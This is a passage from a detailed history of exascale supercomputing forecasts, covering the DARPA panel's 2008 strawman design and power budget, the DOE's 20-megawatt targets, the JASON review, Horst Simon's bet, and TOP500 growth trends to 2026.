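The panel found that no evolutionary path came close, so it started over with what its report called a clean sheet of paper. It designed a strawman, a hypothetical machine worked out in enough detail to test a target. Bill Dally, then at Stanford University and later Nvidia's chief scientist, did most of the work. He assumed silicon chips with 32-nanometer features, which manufacturers would have by 2013, and built upward from the arithmetic unit.

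| Level | Composition | Peak speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 4 arithmetic units and local memory | 6 gigaflop/s | 0.14 watts |
| Chip | 742 cores and shared caches | 4.5 teraflop/s | 214 watts |
| Node | 1 processor chip and 16 memory chips | 4.5 teraflop/s | 230 watts |
| Group | 12 nodes and 12 router chips | 54 teraflop/s | 3.5 kilowatts |
| Rack | 32 groups | 1.7 petaflop/s | 116 kilowatts |
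| Machine | 583 racks | 1 exaflop/s | 67.7 megawatts |

Each core has 4 floating-point units running at 1.5 gigahertz, so it can perform 6 billion operations per second. A processor chip has 742 cores and can perform 4.45 trillion. The machine has 583 × 32 × 12 = 223,872 chips, or 166 million cores, for a total of 0.997 exaflop/s. With 16 gigabytes of memory per chip, it has 3.6 petabytes of memory.

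Power, not space, limited the number of cores on a chip. Dally allowed 150 watts for the active circuits and gave 70 percent of that to the cores, which was enough for 742. The other 30 percent went to the outer caches and to connections with memory and the network. Leakage, the current that passes through transistors even when they are idle, raised the total to 214 watts.

At exascale, each picojoule per operation adds one megawatt to the machine's power use. The arithmetic units used 10.6 megawatts, and the registers, which hold the numbers a unit is working on, used 5.5. Reading an instruction from memory took about 15 picojoules, so the design had four units carry out each instruction together, which reduced the energy to 3.6 picojoules per operation. The nearest data memory used another 3.6 megawatts. The total was 23.3 megawatts, already over DARPA's limit, without counting the energy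 needed to move data out of a core.

The outer caches, main memory, network and disks raised the total to 49.8 megawatts, and leakage raised it to 67.7. Arithmetic used only about a sixth of that power. Memory of all kinds and moving data between parts each used a little under 30 percent, and leakage accounted for the remaining quarter.

The design also exceeded the 500-rack limit, with 583 racks, though Kogge considered that number reasonable for a world-class facility. Scaled down to 20 megawatts, it would have had 177 racks and a peak of 303 petaflop/s, which the panel described as the best that silicon could do within that power limit. This was at least 15 times as fast as the heavyweight projection at the same power, but less than a third of the exascale goal.

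The panel accepted that a machine had to exceed an exaflop on HPL, the benchmark used to rank the TOP500, to count as exascale, but it sized the strawman by peak speed. A machine that achieved 80 percent of its peak on HPL would have needed a quarter more hardware than the strawman to reach an exaflop on the benchmark.

More importantly, the strawman chapter may understate the design's performance, because it counts a fused multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step, as one operation. HPL's formula counts it as two, as did the panel in its figures for Blue Gene. If each unit could complete a multiply-add on every cycle, the strawman's peak on the usual count would be two exaflop/s, and half the machine would give one exaflop/s for about 34 megawatts. The register budget would have to rise slightly, because it covers only three of the four accesses that a multiply-add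 needs. The design would still miss the target, but by a factor of 1.7 instead of 3.4.

### The price of a lower voltage

The strawman's most important energy saving came from running the chips at an unusually low voltage. The energy of an operation is proportional to CV², where C is the capacitance, the amount of charge a circuit stores per volt, and V is the supply voltage. Capacitance falls roughly in proportion to the size of the features on the chip. Because voltage is squared, lowering it by a third cuts the energy by more than half.

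Industry forecasts put 32-nanometer chips at 0.9 volts. According to the panel's table, the arithmetic units alone would take 29 megawatts at an exaflop at that voltage, compared with 10.6 megawatts at 0.6 volts. The table slightly exaggerates the saving, because its 0.9-volt column seems to scale energy linearly with voltage. Under the panel's stated rule, energy scales with the square of voltage, so the 0.9-volt figure should be about 24 megawatts and the saving a factor of 2.25. The strawman uses the 0.6-volt figure, which follows the rule.

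Lowering the supply voltage also slows the processor. A transistor switches on only above a threshold voltage, which the panel took to be 0.25 volts, and the maximum clock speed is roughly proportional to the difference between the supply voltage and this threshold. Lowering the supply from 0.9 to 0.6 volts reduces that difference from 0.65 to 0.35 volts, so the clock speed drops from 2.8 to 1.5 gigahertz. The machine then needs almost twice as many arithmetic units for the same total speed, and programmers have to keep them all busy.

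In his 2011 article, Kogge recalled the chosen voltage as 0.5 volts, the best he thought industry-standard circuits would offer by 2015. The report's table lists 0.6 volts for the 32-nanometer chips in the design and reaches 0.5 only with the next generation, in 2016. By the panel's rules, a 32-nanometer unit at 0.5 volts would use about 30 percent less energy than one at 0.6, and its clock would slow to about 1.1 gigahertz.

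Low voltage also makes circuits less reliable. The gap between "on" and "off" is smaller, so a change in temperature or a small difference between transistors can more easily flip a result. Kogge expected new and more frequent faults of this kind in a machine with more than 4 million chips and almost a billion contacts between chips and boards. Extra hardware can catch many of these errors, but it uses power, which would offset some of the saving from low voltage.

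### The four challenges

The panel grouped the obstacles into four challenges: energy and power, memory and storage, concurrency and locality, and resiliency. It considered energy the most pervasive. The other three followed largely from the power limit, and the panel used the strawman design to quantify them.

The strawman design's clearest compromise was its memory. It had 3.6 petabytes, while the panel's report estimated that an exaflop machine would need about 10 to run HPL in a reasonable time and about 100 to handle the range of problems planned for petaflop machines. The design provided 0.0036 bytes for each flop/s of peak speed, compared with 0.14 for Blue Gene/P. The panel thought this might be acceptable for large problems in which the computation grows faster than the data. Adding memory for other problems would require more power, both in the memory chips and in the links to them.

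Concurrency is the number of operations a machine carries out at once. The strawman design needed about 664 million in every cycle. Programs would have to supply even more, because some operations would always be waiting for data. Kogge observed that realistic applications used only 5 to 10 percent of a machine's peak speed, and he expected that fraction to fall as the number of cores rose. A machine with a thousand times the peak speed might then do only 10 to 100 times as much useful work.

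The panel estimated how often the strawman would fail. Engineers measure failure rates in FITs, or failures per billion hours. At 1,000 FITs each, the processor chips accounted for 224 million of the hardware's total of 777 million. Experience suggested that hardware caused about half of all failures, so the panel doubled the total to 1.55 billion, or one failure every 39 minutes. In the design section, members had assumed about three hours between failures. The mismatch probably arose because members contributed separate parts and Kogge assembled the report in a few months.

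Supercomputers usually survive failures by saving a copy of their memory, called a checkpoint, and restarting from it. Each checkpoint takes time, and each failure wastes the work done since the last one. The panel calculated that, with disks running at realistic speeds, the strawman would do useful work 77 percent of the time, or 52 percent with four times the memory. Saving checkpoints to fast flash memory would raise these figures to 97 and 95 percent. Resiliency was therefore a serious problem, but it had a visible engineering solution, unlike the power needed to move data.

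### From 67 megawatts to 500

The panel called its power figure a "best-case" estimate and listed what it had left out. The memory had no error correction, which would add about 12 percent to the energy of storing and moving its data. The estimate included no power for distributing the clock signal, decoding instructions, calculating addresses or running spare parts. It also assumed the processor fetched exactly the eight bytes it needed, whereas real caches fetch a longer block each time. The figure also excluded power supplies and cooling, which the panel thought could raise a single rack's consumption from 116 kilowatts to more than 200.

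The most consequential assumption was how often programs would need distant data. Kogge explained that only one operation in four would fetch a number from a nearby cache. Of those fetches, one in 12 would go to the memory chips attached to the processor and one in 40 to memory on another module. He wrote that real programs always go to distant memory more often, and that a later study put the actual power at around 500 megawatts.

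This figure is probably based on a calculation in Kogge's Caltech lecture, which traced Linpack through the strawman's memory system and arrived at 475 picojoules per operation, or 475 megawatts at an exaflop. Linpack repeatedly multiplies one row of the matrix by a number and adds the result to another row. For a stretch of 704 operations, Kogge counted 8 reads from other processors' memory, 88 reads from attached memory, 88 write-backs to it and several hundred accesses to the nearest cache. The reads from other processors' memory took a third of the energy, those from attached memory took slightly more than a third, and the write-backs took most of the rest.

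The two estimates differ so much mainly because they assume different rates of memory access. The strawman's power budget allowed one read from attached memory for every 50 operations, while the Linpack calculation assumed one for every 8, plus write-backs. It assumed that each number is read from memory and written back for a single multiplication and addition. A well-tuned HPL program reuses each number many times while it is in the cache, so 500 megawatts is probably much too high for HPL. The figure is more realistic for programs that cannot reuse their data this way.

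The two power figures for the same hypothetical hardware therefore differed by a factor of seven. The panel recognized that no fixed division of power would suit every program, and it sketched a variant in which any level of the machine could draw most or all of a chip's 150 watts while a control circuit limited the total. Such a chip would reach 6.4 teraflop/s on work that stayed in the registers, compared with 4.5 in the basic design, but would slow down when a program needed more data from memory, so the machine's efficiency would vary with the kind of program.

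### How much the method could establish

The bottom-up design showed DARPA which quantities had to change and by how much, which the trend lines could not. Its energy budget showed that perfecting the arithmetic unit would save at most 11 of 68 megawatts, and that the core and its nearest memory alone would exceed the power limit.

This detailed estimate depended on component forecasts, several of them bold. A commodity memory chip in 2008 used about 60 picojoules to deliver one bit. The strawman design used a figure of 3, on the assumption that engineers could build a specialized chip that efficient by 2013. The main memory chips would then draw about 4 megawatts. At 60 picojoules per bit, they would draw about 76, more than the rest of the machine. The voltage, the leakage and the energy of the links between racks were also forecasts. The total of 67.7 megawatts is more precise than these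 forecasts justify, and a fairer reading would be somewhere above 30 megawatts, probably well above.

The power estimate was precise enough to answer DARPA's question. Nearly everything it left out would have increased the power, so the panel could safely rule out an exaflop machine running on 20 megawatts in 2015 with the technology it considered. The panel was right, but this was not a demanding test of its method, because the TOP500 trend lines did not reach an exaflop by 2015 either.

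The panel was less successful in choosing which existing machines to project, because it left out hybrids, the class that later included Frontier. The strawman design was more accurate. Its chip resembled a GPU, with hundreds of simple cores, a modest clock speed and several arithmetic units sharing each instruction. Richards and Campbell noted in 2010 that GPUs achieved their speed by many of the means the study had projected, and considered GPUs a useful stand-in for future large systems.

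The design is also a poor guide to when an exaflop machine would become practical, because it assumed technology available around 2013 and later chips would be better. In the panel's table, the energy of an arithmetic operation falls from 10.6 picojoules in 2013 to 3.7 in 2019. The energy of sending data between racks would not fall automatically in the same way, so the table is not enough to predict when the whole machine would become practical.

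Kogge's own forecasts were correspondingly imprecise. In 2011 he told readers of *The Tops in Flops* not to expect an exaflop machine "anytime soon" and thought that building one would take a coordinated effort of a decade or more. Frontier, an exaflop machine, appeared 11 years later.

DARPA responded by dropping the goal of a building-size machine but keeping the energy target. In 2010 it started the Ubiquitous High Performance Computing program, which aimed at powerful machines the size of a single rack, even if filling a building with them proved too expensive. In its initial request to industry, which Kogge included in his 2009 slides, DARPA asked for 50 gigaflops per watt for a whole system, which is the efficiency of an exaflop in 20 megawatts.

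## Official targets and expert reviews, 2009 to 2016

In December 2009, the U.S. Department of Energy held a workshop on building an exaflop machine by 2018 that would use no more than 20 megawatts. Fifteen months earlier, the DARPA panel had ruled out such a machine by 2015. The department's planners knew of this finding, but they allowed three more years and expected funded research to make the machine possible.

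### The estimates of 2007

About 450 researchers had already discussed exascale computing at three town hall meetings between April and June 2007. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Modeling and Simulation at the Exascale for Energy and the Environment*, written by the meetings' organizers, projected an exascale machine by about 2022 if hardware trends continued under "business as usual", and said that enough investment might bring that forward to about 2017. It described keeping power below 20 megawatts as "perhaps achievable", but warned that hurrying would reduce efficiency somewhat. Frontier matched the later date, but the department spent heavily to achieve that, so the business-as-usual forecast was partly lucky.

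In *Challenges on the Path to Exaflop/s Computing* (2007), Horst Simon, one of the organizers, listed the power estimates then in circulation: 20 megawatts from extending IBM's Blue Gene designs, 179 from extending AMD's processors, and 130, which he attributed to the town hall report. He also gave the DARPA panel's unfinished total, which had reached 60 megawatts.

The figures of 20 and 179 megawatts came from a Berkeley Lab study of the computer needed to run a climate model at a resolution of about a kilometer, and did not describe exaflop machines. Multiplying the processors, cores and speed per core in Simon's table gives a peak of about 10 petaflop/s for each design. At the same efficiency, an exaflop machine would have needed about 2 gigawatts with Blue Gene hardware or 18 gigawatts with AMD hardware. The study was meant to show that customized low-power processors could run the model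 on 3 megawatts, so climate scientists would not need to build an exaflop machine.

The same month, a working group of engineers published its own estimates in *Architecture Working Group* (Bergman and Craymer, 2007). The group allowed 10 to 20 megawatts for arithmetic, at 10 to 20 picojoules per operation. It added 30 megawatts for memory, assuming that each operation made one memory reference and that a tenth of these missed the cache, each moving 100 bits at 3 picojoules per bit. A second design, for 2018, used 250,000 modules of stacked chips drawing 1 to 2 kilowatts each, or 250 to 500 megawatts in total. The group thought that power management and reversible logic, an experimental kind of circuit that recovers some of the energy it uses, might reduce this to between 25 and 50 megawatts.

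None of these calculations arrived at an exaflop machine within 20 megawatts.

### Where 20 megawatts came from

The 20-megawatt limit came mainly from an electricity budget. Participants in the 2009 workshop assumed the cheapest power available in the United States, at less than 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. They estimated that each megawatt would cost about $1 million a year, including cooling and power distribution. They capped the purchase price at $200 million and wanted the running cost to stay below it. According to the U.S. Department of Energy workshop report, these costs and the power density that a machine room could handle led them to the limit.

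The cost rule alone does not produce the 20-megawatt limit. At $1 million per megawatt-year, a 20-megawatt machine costs $20 million a year to power, so its power bill takes ten years to equal the purchase price. Over a five-year life, the rule would have allowed 40 megawatts. The workshop participants acknowledged that the limit was "movable, but at great cost and design risk".

The 20-megawatt figure was also older than this justification. The town hall organizers had named it in 2007, and DARPA had reached it by roughly doubling the power of a large petaflop machine. JASON later described 20 megawatts as the typical load of a large modern data center. All these explanations concern how much power a laboratory could afford and supply, not a limit that physics or the properties of chips set for an exaflop machine.

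The 2018 target date had even less justification. Participants took it as given, since the workshop's stated purpose was to identify the obstacles to building exascale computers by then. They could not agree on whether a chip of 2018 would perform 1 or 10 teraflop/s, so they kept both designs, with a million nodes for the slower chip and a hundred thousand for the faster one.

### A plan that depended on new memory

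By 2010 the department's laboratories had turned the workshop's assumptions into a draft plan. *A decadal DOE plan for providing exascale applications and technologies for DOE*, by Stevens, White and colleagues, set targets for an intermediate machine and the final one. The efficiency row below is calculated from each machine's speed and power.

| | 2010 | "2015" | "2018" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | 2 petaflop/s | 200 petaflop/s | 1 exaflop/s |
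| Power | 6 megawatts | 15 megawatts | 20 megawatts |
| Efficiency (gigaflops per watt) | 0.33 | 13 | 50 |
| Memory | 0.3 petabytes | 5 petabytes | 32 to 64 petabytes |

Efficiency had to improve 150-fold in eight years, or by a factor of 1.87 per year. In the same spring, Simon put the historical rate at about 1.5. At that rate, an exaflop in 2018 would have needed about 117 megawatts. Most of the improvement also had to come early, with a fortyfold gain by 2015. That year the No. 1 system was still Tianhe-2, at 33.9 petaflop/s on HPL, so the plan was well behind schedule at its first checkpoint.

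Stevens and colleagues quoted the DARPA panel's warning about energy in the same slides and proposed paying for better components, most importantly memory. They estimated that about $20 million of development would produce memory that used 30 picojoules per bit in 2018, while $100 million would reduce this to 7 and $150 million to 4. If a machine moves 0.2 bytes per operation, its memory would draw about 48, 11 or 6 megawatts at an exaflop.

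In *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges*, John Shalf, Sudip Dosanjh and John Morrison wrote that the machine had to cost less than $200 million, use less than 20 megawatts and be delivered in 2018, with everything else about the design left open. They calculated that standard memory would push the power above 70 megawatts at 0.2 bytes per operation. This is higher than the simple multiplication gives, probably because it includes overheads. Without investment in memory, staying within 20 megawatts meant cutting the data rate to less than 0.02 bytes per operation, which few applications could tolerate.

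The plan and the engineering study were compatible, at least in principle, because the DARPA panel had asked what mainstream technology would deliver by 2015, while the department asked what it would have to buy to reach exascale by 2018. When people repeated the date and the power together, they could easily omit the conditions attached to them. *A DOE Laboratory plan for providing exascale*, another set of slides from 2010, by the DOE Exascale Initiative, set a goal of exascale simulation capability by 2020, which is consistent with delivering a machine in 2018 and spending two years making it useful.

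### The argument for going ahead anyway

Kogge doubted the department's power figure but still wanted an exascale machine built. In *Exascale Research*, Snir, Gropp and Kogge (2011) compared the goal of 20 megawatts with the strawman design's total of nearly 70 megawatts and Kogge's later estimate of more than 400. They expected research and development to cost billions of dollars, and maintenance, including power and cooling, to cost possibly hundreds of millions a year.

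Snir and colleagues argued that delaying an exascale machine until chips improved might save little, because the improvement was coming to an end. The semiconductor industry's roadmap forecast features of 7.5 nanometers, about 30 silicon atoms across, by 2024. The group expected chip performance to level off in the mid-2020s, with no replacement technology ready. An exaflop machine might then cost about as much in twenty years as in ten. They warned that deciding not to build one around 2020 could mean going without one for several decades.

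They also considered a brute-force approach, a machine that would draw 500 megawatts or more and cover many football fields. Such a machine would fail often, and its size would slow communication between its parts. The United States would also lose any advantage over a rival willing to spend more. They preferred research into chips and algorithms that moved less data.

Their argument holds up better than their power estimate of 400 megawatts, roughly twenty times what Frontier used. Frontier does not test their case against waiting, because that case depended on a plateau that had not yet begun when Frontier arrived. The slow growth of the top speed since 2022 is at least consistent with what they feared.

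### The JASON review of 2013

The department and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, then asked JASON to assess the technical challenges and the consequences of missing an exascale date of about 2020. In April 2013, JASON reported that a machine with a *peak* speed of one exaflop/s that used no more than 20 megawatts could probably be built in 6 to 10 years, but it would have too little memory and bandwidth for many of the department's applications.

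Livermore's newest Blue Gene ran Linpack at 16 petaflop/s on about 8 megawatts. JASON estimated that scaling it up to an exaflop would take 400 megawatts and cost $400 million a year in electricity. JASON was optimistic about power because it expected the energy used for arithmetic to fall from 25 picojoules per operation to 4 by 2020. Even in 2013, an exaflop machine with arithmetic units and no memory would have needed only 25 megawatts, though it would have been useless.

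Memory was the harder problem, in both money and energy. JASON expected memory to cost at least $1 per gigabyte in 2020, so one byte for each flop/s of peak speed would cost at least $1 billion, several times the budget for a whole machine. It considered 50 petabytes, a twentieth as much memory, more realistic. Moving one byte per operation would take another 40 megawatts in 2020, and the department's existing programs needed about 3 to 5 bytes per operation. At that rate, moving their data at full speed would take 120 to 200 megawatts.

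JASON illustrated the effect with a typical processor, assuming that arithmetic speed would double every 18 months and memory bandwidth every three years. By 2020 the processor would have a peak of 4 teraflop/s, but a program would have to perform 32 operations per byte fetched from memory to reach it. A program that performed one operation for every two bytes, which JASON considered optimistic for scientific codes, would run at 63 gigaflop/s, or about 1.5 percent of peak.

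The forecast about speed and power was right. Frontier appeared nine years after the review, within the forecast window of 2019 to 2023. It drew slightly more than 20 megawatts, but its HPL speed was 10 percent above an exaflop and its peak speed was higher still, so a machine with a peak of exactly one exaflop would have stayed within the 20-megawatt limit. The four-year window made the forecast easier to get right. JASON also reproduced a chart in which even the most promising designs might not reach 20 picojoules per operation until 2024, so its own evidence pointed to the late end of the window.

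JASON's forecast about bandwidth has also held up well. El Capitan's HPCG score is about 0.6 percent of its peak speed, lower than JASON's 1.5 percent, although HPCG does less arithmetic per byte than JASON's example. HPCG is a poor measure of memory capacity, and a low percentage of a very large peak can still be a large gain over earlier machines. Whether the machines failed to meet "many" application requirements, as JASON predicted, depends on which applications one counts.

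JASON advised against aiming for an exaflop around 2020. It recommended machines that sustained 1, 10 and eventually 100 petaflop/s on the department's real programs within 5 megawatts. It found no national security need for an exaflop by 2020, and thought the United States could keep its lead in computing through research.

### Simon's bet

Simon had helped set the target by co-chairing the 2007 town halls and, with Shalf and Morrison, leading the workshop session on power in 2009. In 2010 he bet $1,000 that no exascale machine would exist by 2019. Thomas Lippert, head of the supercomputing center at Jülich in Germany, took the other side, and in June 2011 the two doubled the stakes at a conference in Hamburg.

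Their reasons then were mostly financial and organizational. According to Scientific Computing World's *Contrary bets on a computational future*, Simon thought that US agencies were poorly coordinated and that the budget could not cover the necessary technology, even with $126 million newly earmarked for advanced computing. "Everyone is talking about exascale but nobody is doing anything about it," he said. Lippert pointed to three newly funded European research projects, a European software initiative and the continent's shared supercomputing infrastructure.

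By May 2013 Simon had set out a fuller technical case in TOP500's *"No Exascale for You!" An Interview with Berkeley Lab's Horst Simon*. He rejected extending the TOP500's straight line for another decade, because clock speeds had stalled and nobody knew which kind of processor would lead to an exaflop. He regarded the recent improvement in energy efficiency as a one-time gain from switching to accelerators and simpler cores around 2010. He also argued that moving data would take more energy than arithmetic and that memory was growing too slowly. He saw a problem with the benchmark too, because he expected a Linpack run on an exaflop machine to take five or six days.

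He also made the terms precise. Lippert would win if a machine with an Rmax above one exaflop/s was No. 1 on the TOP500 by November 2019. Simon won, as Summit still led that list at far less than one exaflop/s. Waldrip (2019) had reported in June that the first exascale machine was not due until 2021.

Some of Simon's reasons were weaker than his conclusion. He said the most efficient system of 2013 needed 1 to 2 megawatts per petaflop/s, but JASON's figures for the Livermore machine give 0.5. Efficiency then improved about 25-fold by the time of Frontier, so the gain from 2010 was not the last. Simon had allowed for this by saying the trend could not continue without new technology, but that condition makes his claim hard to test. Running the benchmark was not an obstacle either, because a Linpack run on an exaflop machine can take less than two hours. His earlier point about budgets probably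 explains more of the delay, since the department did not launch its main exascale project until 2016.

Simon also disliked the target itself. He recalled that the organizers of the town halls had not wanted to call their proposal an "exascale" initiative. Ray Orbach, then head of the department's Office of Science, thought the word would help Congress understand and support the proposal. Simon thought the name turned a research program into a race toward a fixed number, and that people would see the program as a failure if it missed that number, however good the science.

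### From 2018 to 2023 and back to 2021

The official date had already slipped when JASON began its review, which refers to "the 2020 time frame". It slipped again in November 2014, when the U.S. Department of Energy's *Preliminary Conceptual Design for an Exascale Computing Initiative* (2014) promised "capable exascale" systems by 2023 and kept the power target at around 20 megawatts. The planners warned that incremental improvements would lead to systems that needed hundreds of megawatts.

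They also redefined success as a capable exascale system with a hundred times the *sustained* performance of the machines of the day, which brought the goal closer to JASON's advice to design for real programs. The new goal was not necessarily easier to meet. On Linpack, a hundredfold gain over Livermore's 16 petaflop/s would be 1.6 exaflop/s, which no machine on the TOP500 reached until El Capitan in November 2024.

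In 2015 a subcommittee of the Department of Energy's advisory committee on scientific computing wrote that it "strongly endorses" the plan, while acknowledging the risks. President Obama created the National Strategic Computing Initiative the same year, with exascale computing among its aims. In 2016 the department launched a seven-year, $1.8 billion effort to develop the software, described in the Exascale Computing Project's *Foundations to National Progress*.

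The date then moved earlier. By February 2018, the department expected Aurora in 2021 and Frontier and El Capitan in 2021 or 2022, according to Route Fifty's *Exascale* (2018). The power limit became less prominent. In 2024 the Exascale Computing Project praised Frontier as "incredibly energy efficient" for using less than 30 megawatts, though a 30-megawatt system would have counted as a failure in 2010.

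The department's 2014 forecast was its most accurate, even though it was for nine years ahead, about as far as the 2009 workshop's. By 2014 the planners had seen five more years of slow progress and were asking for a program large enough to pay for the machines. The table compares the forecasts with Frontier.

| Forecaster | Year | Predicted date of an exaflop | Power (megawatts) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
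| U.S. Department of Energy town halls, existing trends | 2007 | About 2022 | Under 20 "perhaps achievable" | Right year, power slightly higher |
| U.S. Department of Energy town halls, with investment | 2007 | About 2017 | Less efficient than a later machine | Five years too early |
| Bergman and Craymer, stacked-chip design | 2007 | 2018 | 250 to 500, or 25 to 50 with new techniques | Four years too early, lower power range close |
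| DARPA panel | 2008 | Not by 2015 within 20 megawatts | 68 for its own design | Right |
| Stevens and colleagues | 2010 | 2018 | 20 | Four years too early, power nearly right |
| Lippert | 2010 to 2011 | By 2019 | None given | Wrong |
| Simon | 2010 to 2013 | Not by November 2019 | None given | Right |
| Snir and colleagues | 2011 | Around 2020, as a goal | More than 400 for the DARPA design | Date roughly right, power about 20 times too high |
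| JASON, by peak speed | 2013 | 2019 to 2023 | 20 | Right |
| U.S. Department of Energy | 2014 | By 2023 | About 20 | Met a year early, power slightly higher |
| Department of Energy timeline in Route Fifty | 2018 | 2021 | None given | One year too early |

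## List statistics: how growth slowed after 2008 and 2013

The speed of the No. 500 system on the TOP500 has grown more slowly since 2008, when forecasters were extrapolating the earlier growth rate to an exaflop. Growth in the average speed of all 500 systems slowed in 2013. In 2015 the list's editors attributed the 2008 slowdown mainly to the number of processors in each machine, which had almost stopped growing. Growth at No. 500 slowed again around 2019, but much of that slowdown is probably due to machines that never appear on the list.

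### Two bends, five years apart

Strohmaier and colleagues fitted separate exponential curves to the No. 500 series before and after 2008, and to the average before and after 2013. Both series grew by a factor of 1.91 per year until 2008, when the No. 500 system's annual growth factor fell to 1.55, slightly below Moore's law. The average grew at the same rate as before until 2013, then slowed similarly.

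The average could stay on its earlier growth trend longer because a few very fast machines largely determine it, so a handful of large purchases can offset slower growth in the typical machine. In June 2026 the average speed was 37 petaflop/s, while the No. 85 system ran at 24.5 and the No. 250 system at 6.75, so more than 400 of the 500 machines were below average.

This probably happened between 2008 and 2013. From Roadrunner to Tianhe-2, the top speed grew by a factor of 2.0 per year, faster than the old trend. Tianhe-2 then held first place for six lists in a row, and the average lost its main source of growth. It still supplied 9 percent of the list's total speed in June 2015.

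Neither the No. 1 systems, with an annual growth factor of 1.89 from 1993 to 2014, nor the Gordon Bell Prize winners, with 1.85, showed early signs of the slowdown.

In 2015, the evidence for slower growth was stronger for the No. 500 system than for the average, because the slowdown had lasted about 14 lists for the former and only about five for the latter. The Next Platform (2015), a trade publication, reported that July that growth from list to list had been at an all-time low for two years. It expected new machines at national laboratories to change the curve again within two or three years. This was a reasonable prediction from five lists, but the average never returned to its earlier growth rate.

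### Sockets times speed

A socket holds one processor package, which may contain many cores. A machine's speed is its number of sockets multiplied by its speed per socket, so the annual growth factors of these two quantities also multiply. Performance had grown by a factor of 1.91 per year, against 1.59 for Moore's law. The editors suspected that the excess factor of 1.20 came from adding sockets.

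To test this, they used only the new systems from each list, because machines that stay on for several lists would add old technology to the data for later years. They also excluded machines with accelerators, vector processors, or SIMD processors (which apply one instruction to many pieces of data at once), because these chips differ too much from ordinary processors for socket counts to be comparable.

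The table gives their annual factors and, calculated from those, the growth each would produce over 11 years.

| | Per year, before 2008 | Per year, after 2008 | Over 11 years at the earlier rate | Over 11 years at the later rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sockets per system | 1.29 | 1.07 | 16-fold | 2-fold |
| Speed per socket | 1.45 | 1.45 | 60-fold | 60-fold |
| Product of the two | 1.87 | 1.55 | 980-fold | 125-fold |
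| Growth on the full list | 1.91 | 1.55 (No. 500) | 1,230-fold | 125-fold |

The slowdown of 2008 came mostly from slower growth in the number of sockets, since speed per socket grew at the same rate throughout. The growth factor for the full list fell from 1.91 to 1.55, a ratio of 1.23, while the growth factor for sockets fell from 1.29 to 1.07, a ratio of 1.21. On a logarithmic scale, where factors add, sockets account for about 90 percent of the change. The remaining tenth arises because multiplying socket growth by growth in speed per socket gives 1.87 for the period before 2008, slightly below the measured 1.91. Rounding or the editors' removal of some machines could explain that gap.

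Extra cores kept speed per socket growing steadily after the speed of single cores stagnated. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* gives the common explanation that growth slowed after 2008 because Dennard scaling ended. If sockets kept improving at their old rate, the end of Dennard scaling cannot have caused the slowdown by making them slower. It could still have contributed by raising power use, because once voltage stopped falling, faster sockets tended to draw more electricity and a machine room could support fewer of them.

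The decomposition also shows that added sockets supplied about 40 percent of the growth before 2008, again on a logarithmic scale. By extending the line 11 years, the forecasters of 2008 implicitly assumed that the number of sockets per machine would grow another 16-fold and that someone would buy and power them all. The forecast therefore depended on budgets and electricity as well as technology.

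### What the sample left out

The editors excluded accelerated machines, so their analysis doesn't show whether those machines had also stopped growing in size or how quickly accelerators were improving. Applying the same rule today would exclude more than half the list, a far larger share than it did then. In June 2026, 276 of the 500 systems had accelerators, and by November 291 did.

The loss would be especially large among new machines, which the method relies on. According to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around*, new systems added 1.48 exaflop/s of peak speed to the November 2025 list. 21 of these systems, all pairing Intel processors with Nvidia GPUs, supplied 47 percent of it.

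Excluding machines with accelerators may also have biased the original result. After 2008 some buyers of very large machines switched to accelerators, and each switch removed a large machine from the sample. The average number of sockets in the remaining machines could then level off even if the big buyers were spending as much as before. This effect could have been considerable near the top of the list, but it was probably minor in the lower ranks, because the No. 500 series includes every kind of machine and its growth slowed to the same 1.55.

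As a rough check, dividing the core counts in TOP500 by the cores per processor gives 158,976 sockets for Fugaku and 45,360 for LineShine, two recent machines without accelerators.

| | Fugaku | LineShine |
|---|---|---|
| First No. 1 ranking | 2020 | 2026 |
| Sockets | 158,976 | 45,360 |
| Cores per socket | 48 | 304 |
| HPL speed per socket (teraflop/s) | 2.8 | 48 |
| Machine power per socket (watts) | 190 | 930 |

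LineShine is five times as fast as Fugaku with less than a third of the sockets. Here too the gain came from faster sockets, with performance per socket rising 17-fold in about six years. But each socket also accounts for five times as much power and holds six times as many cores. Socket count, which was a fair measure of a machine's size in 2008, is therefore a much poorer one now.

### The list since 2015

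The editors estimated that at the new rate, performance would grow by a factor of about 100 in 11 years, compared with about 1,000 at the earlier rate. They also warned that the approaching end of Moore's law would slow growth further. Eleven more years of lists are now available to check these predictions.

| | June 2015 | June 2019 | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 (petaflop/s) | 33.9 | 148.6 | 2,198 | 2,198 |
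| Sum of all 500 (petaflop/s) | 361 | 1,560 | 18,730 | 19,570 |
| No. 500 (petaflop/s) | 0.165 | 1.022 | 2.662 | 2.857 |

From June 2015 to June 2026, the speed of the No. 1 system grew 65-fold, the combined speed of all 500 systems grew 52-fold, and the speed of the No. 500 system grew 16-fold. At a growth factor of 1.91 per year, each would have grown about 1,230-fold. All three also grew less than the editors' figure of 100-fold.

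| Annual growth factor | June 2015 to June 2019 | June 2019 to June 2026 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | 1.45 | 1.47 | 1.46 |
| Sum of all 500 | 1.44 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| No. 500 | 1.58 | 1.15 | 1.29 |

Counting to November 2026 lowers the factors for the whole period slightly, to 1.44, 1.42 and 1.28.

The No. 500 system's growth factor of 1.29 per year for the whole period averages two very different rates. Until 2019 its performance grew by a factor of 1.58 per year, about as fast as the editors had found for the years after 2008. Since then it has grown by a factor of only 1.15 per year, so its doubling time has risen from a year and a half to five years. The combined performance of all 500 systems and the speed of the No. 1 system show no such break.

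The growth rate of the entry level fell once, fairly abruptly, around 2019 or 2020, and has been nearly constant since. In November 2020, TOP500 (2020) reported a "flattening performance growth curve", with the entry level up from 1.23 to 1.32 petaflop/s in six months. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (Balci, 2026) gives an entry level of 2.13 petaflop/s for June 2024. These figures imply that the entry level grew by a factor of 1.14 a year from late 2020 to mid-2024, and 1.13 a year from then until November 2026.

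In June 2019, the No. 1 system was 145 times as fast as the No. 500 system. Nearly all the net growth in that ratio since 1993 came after that.

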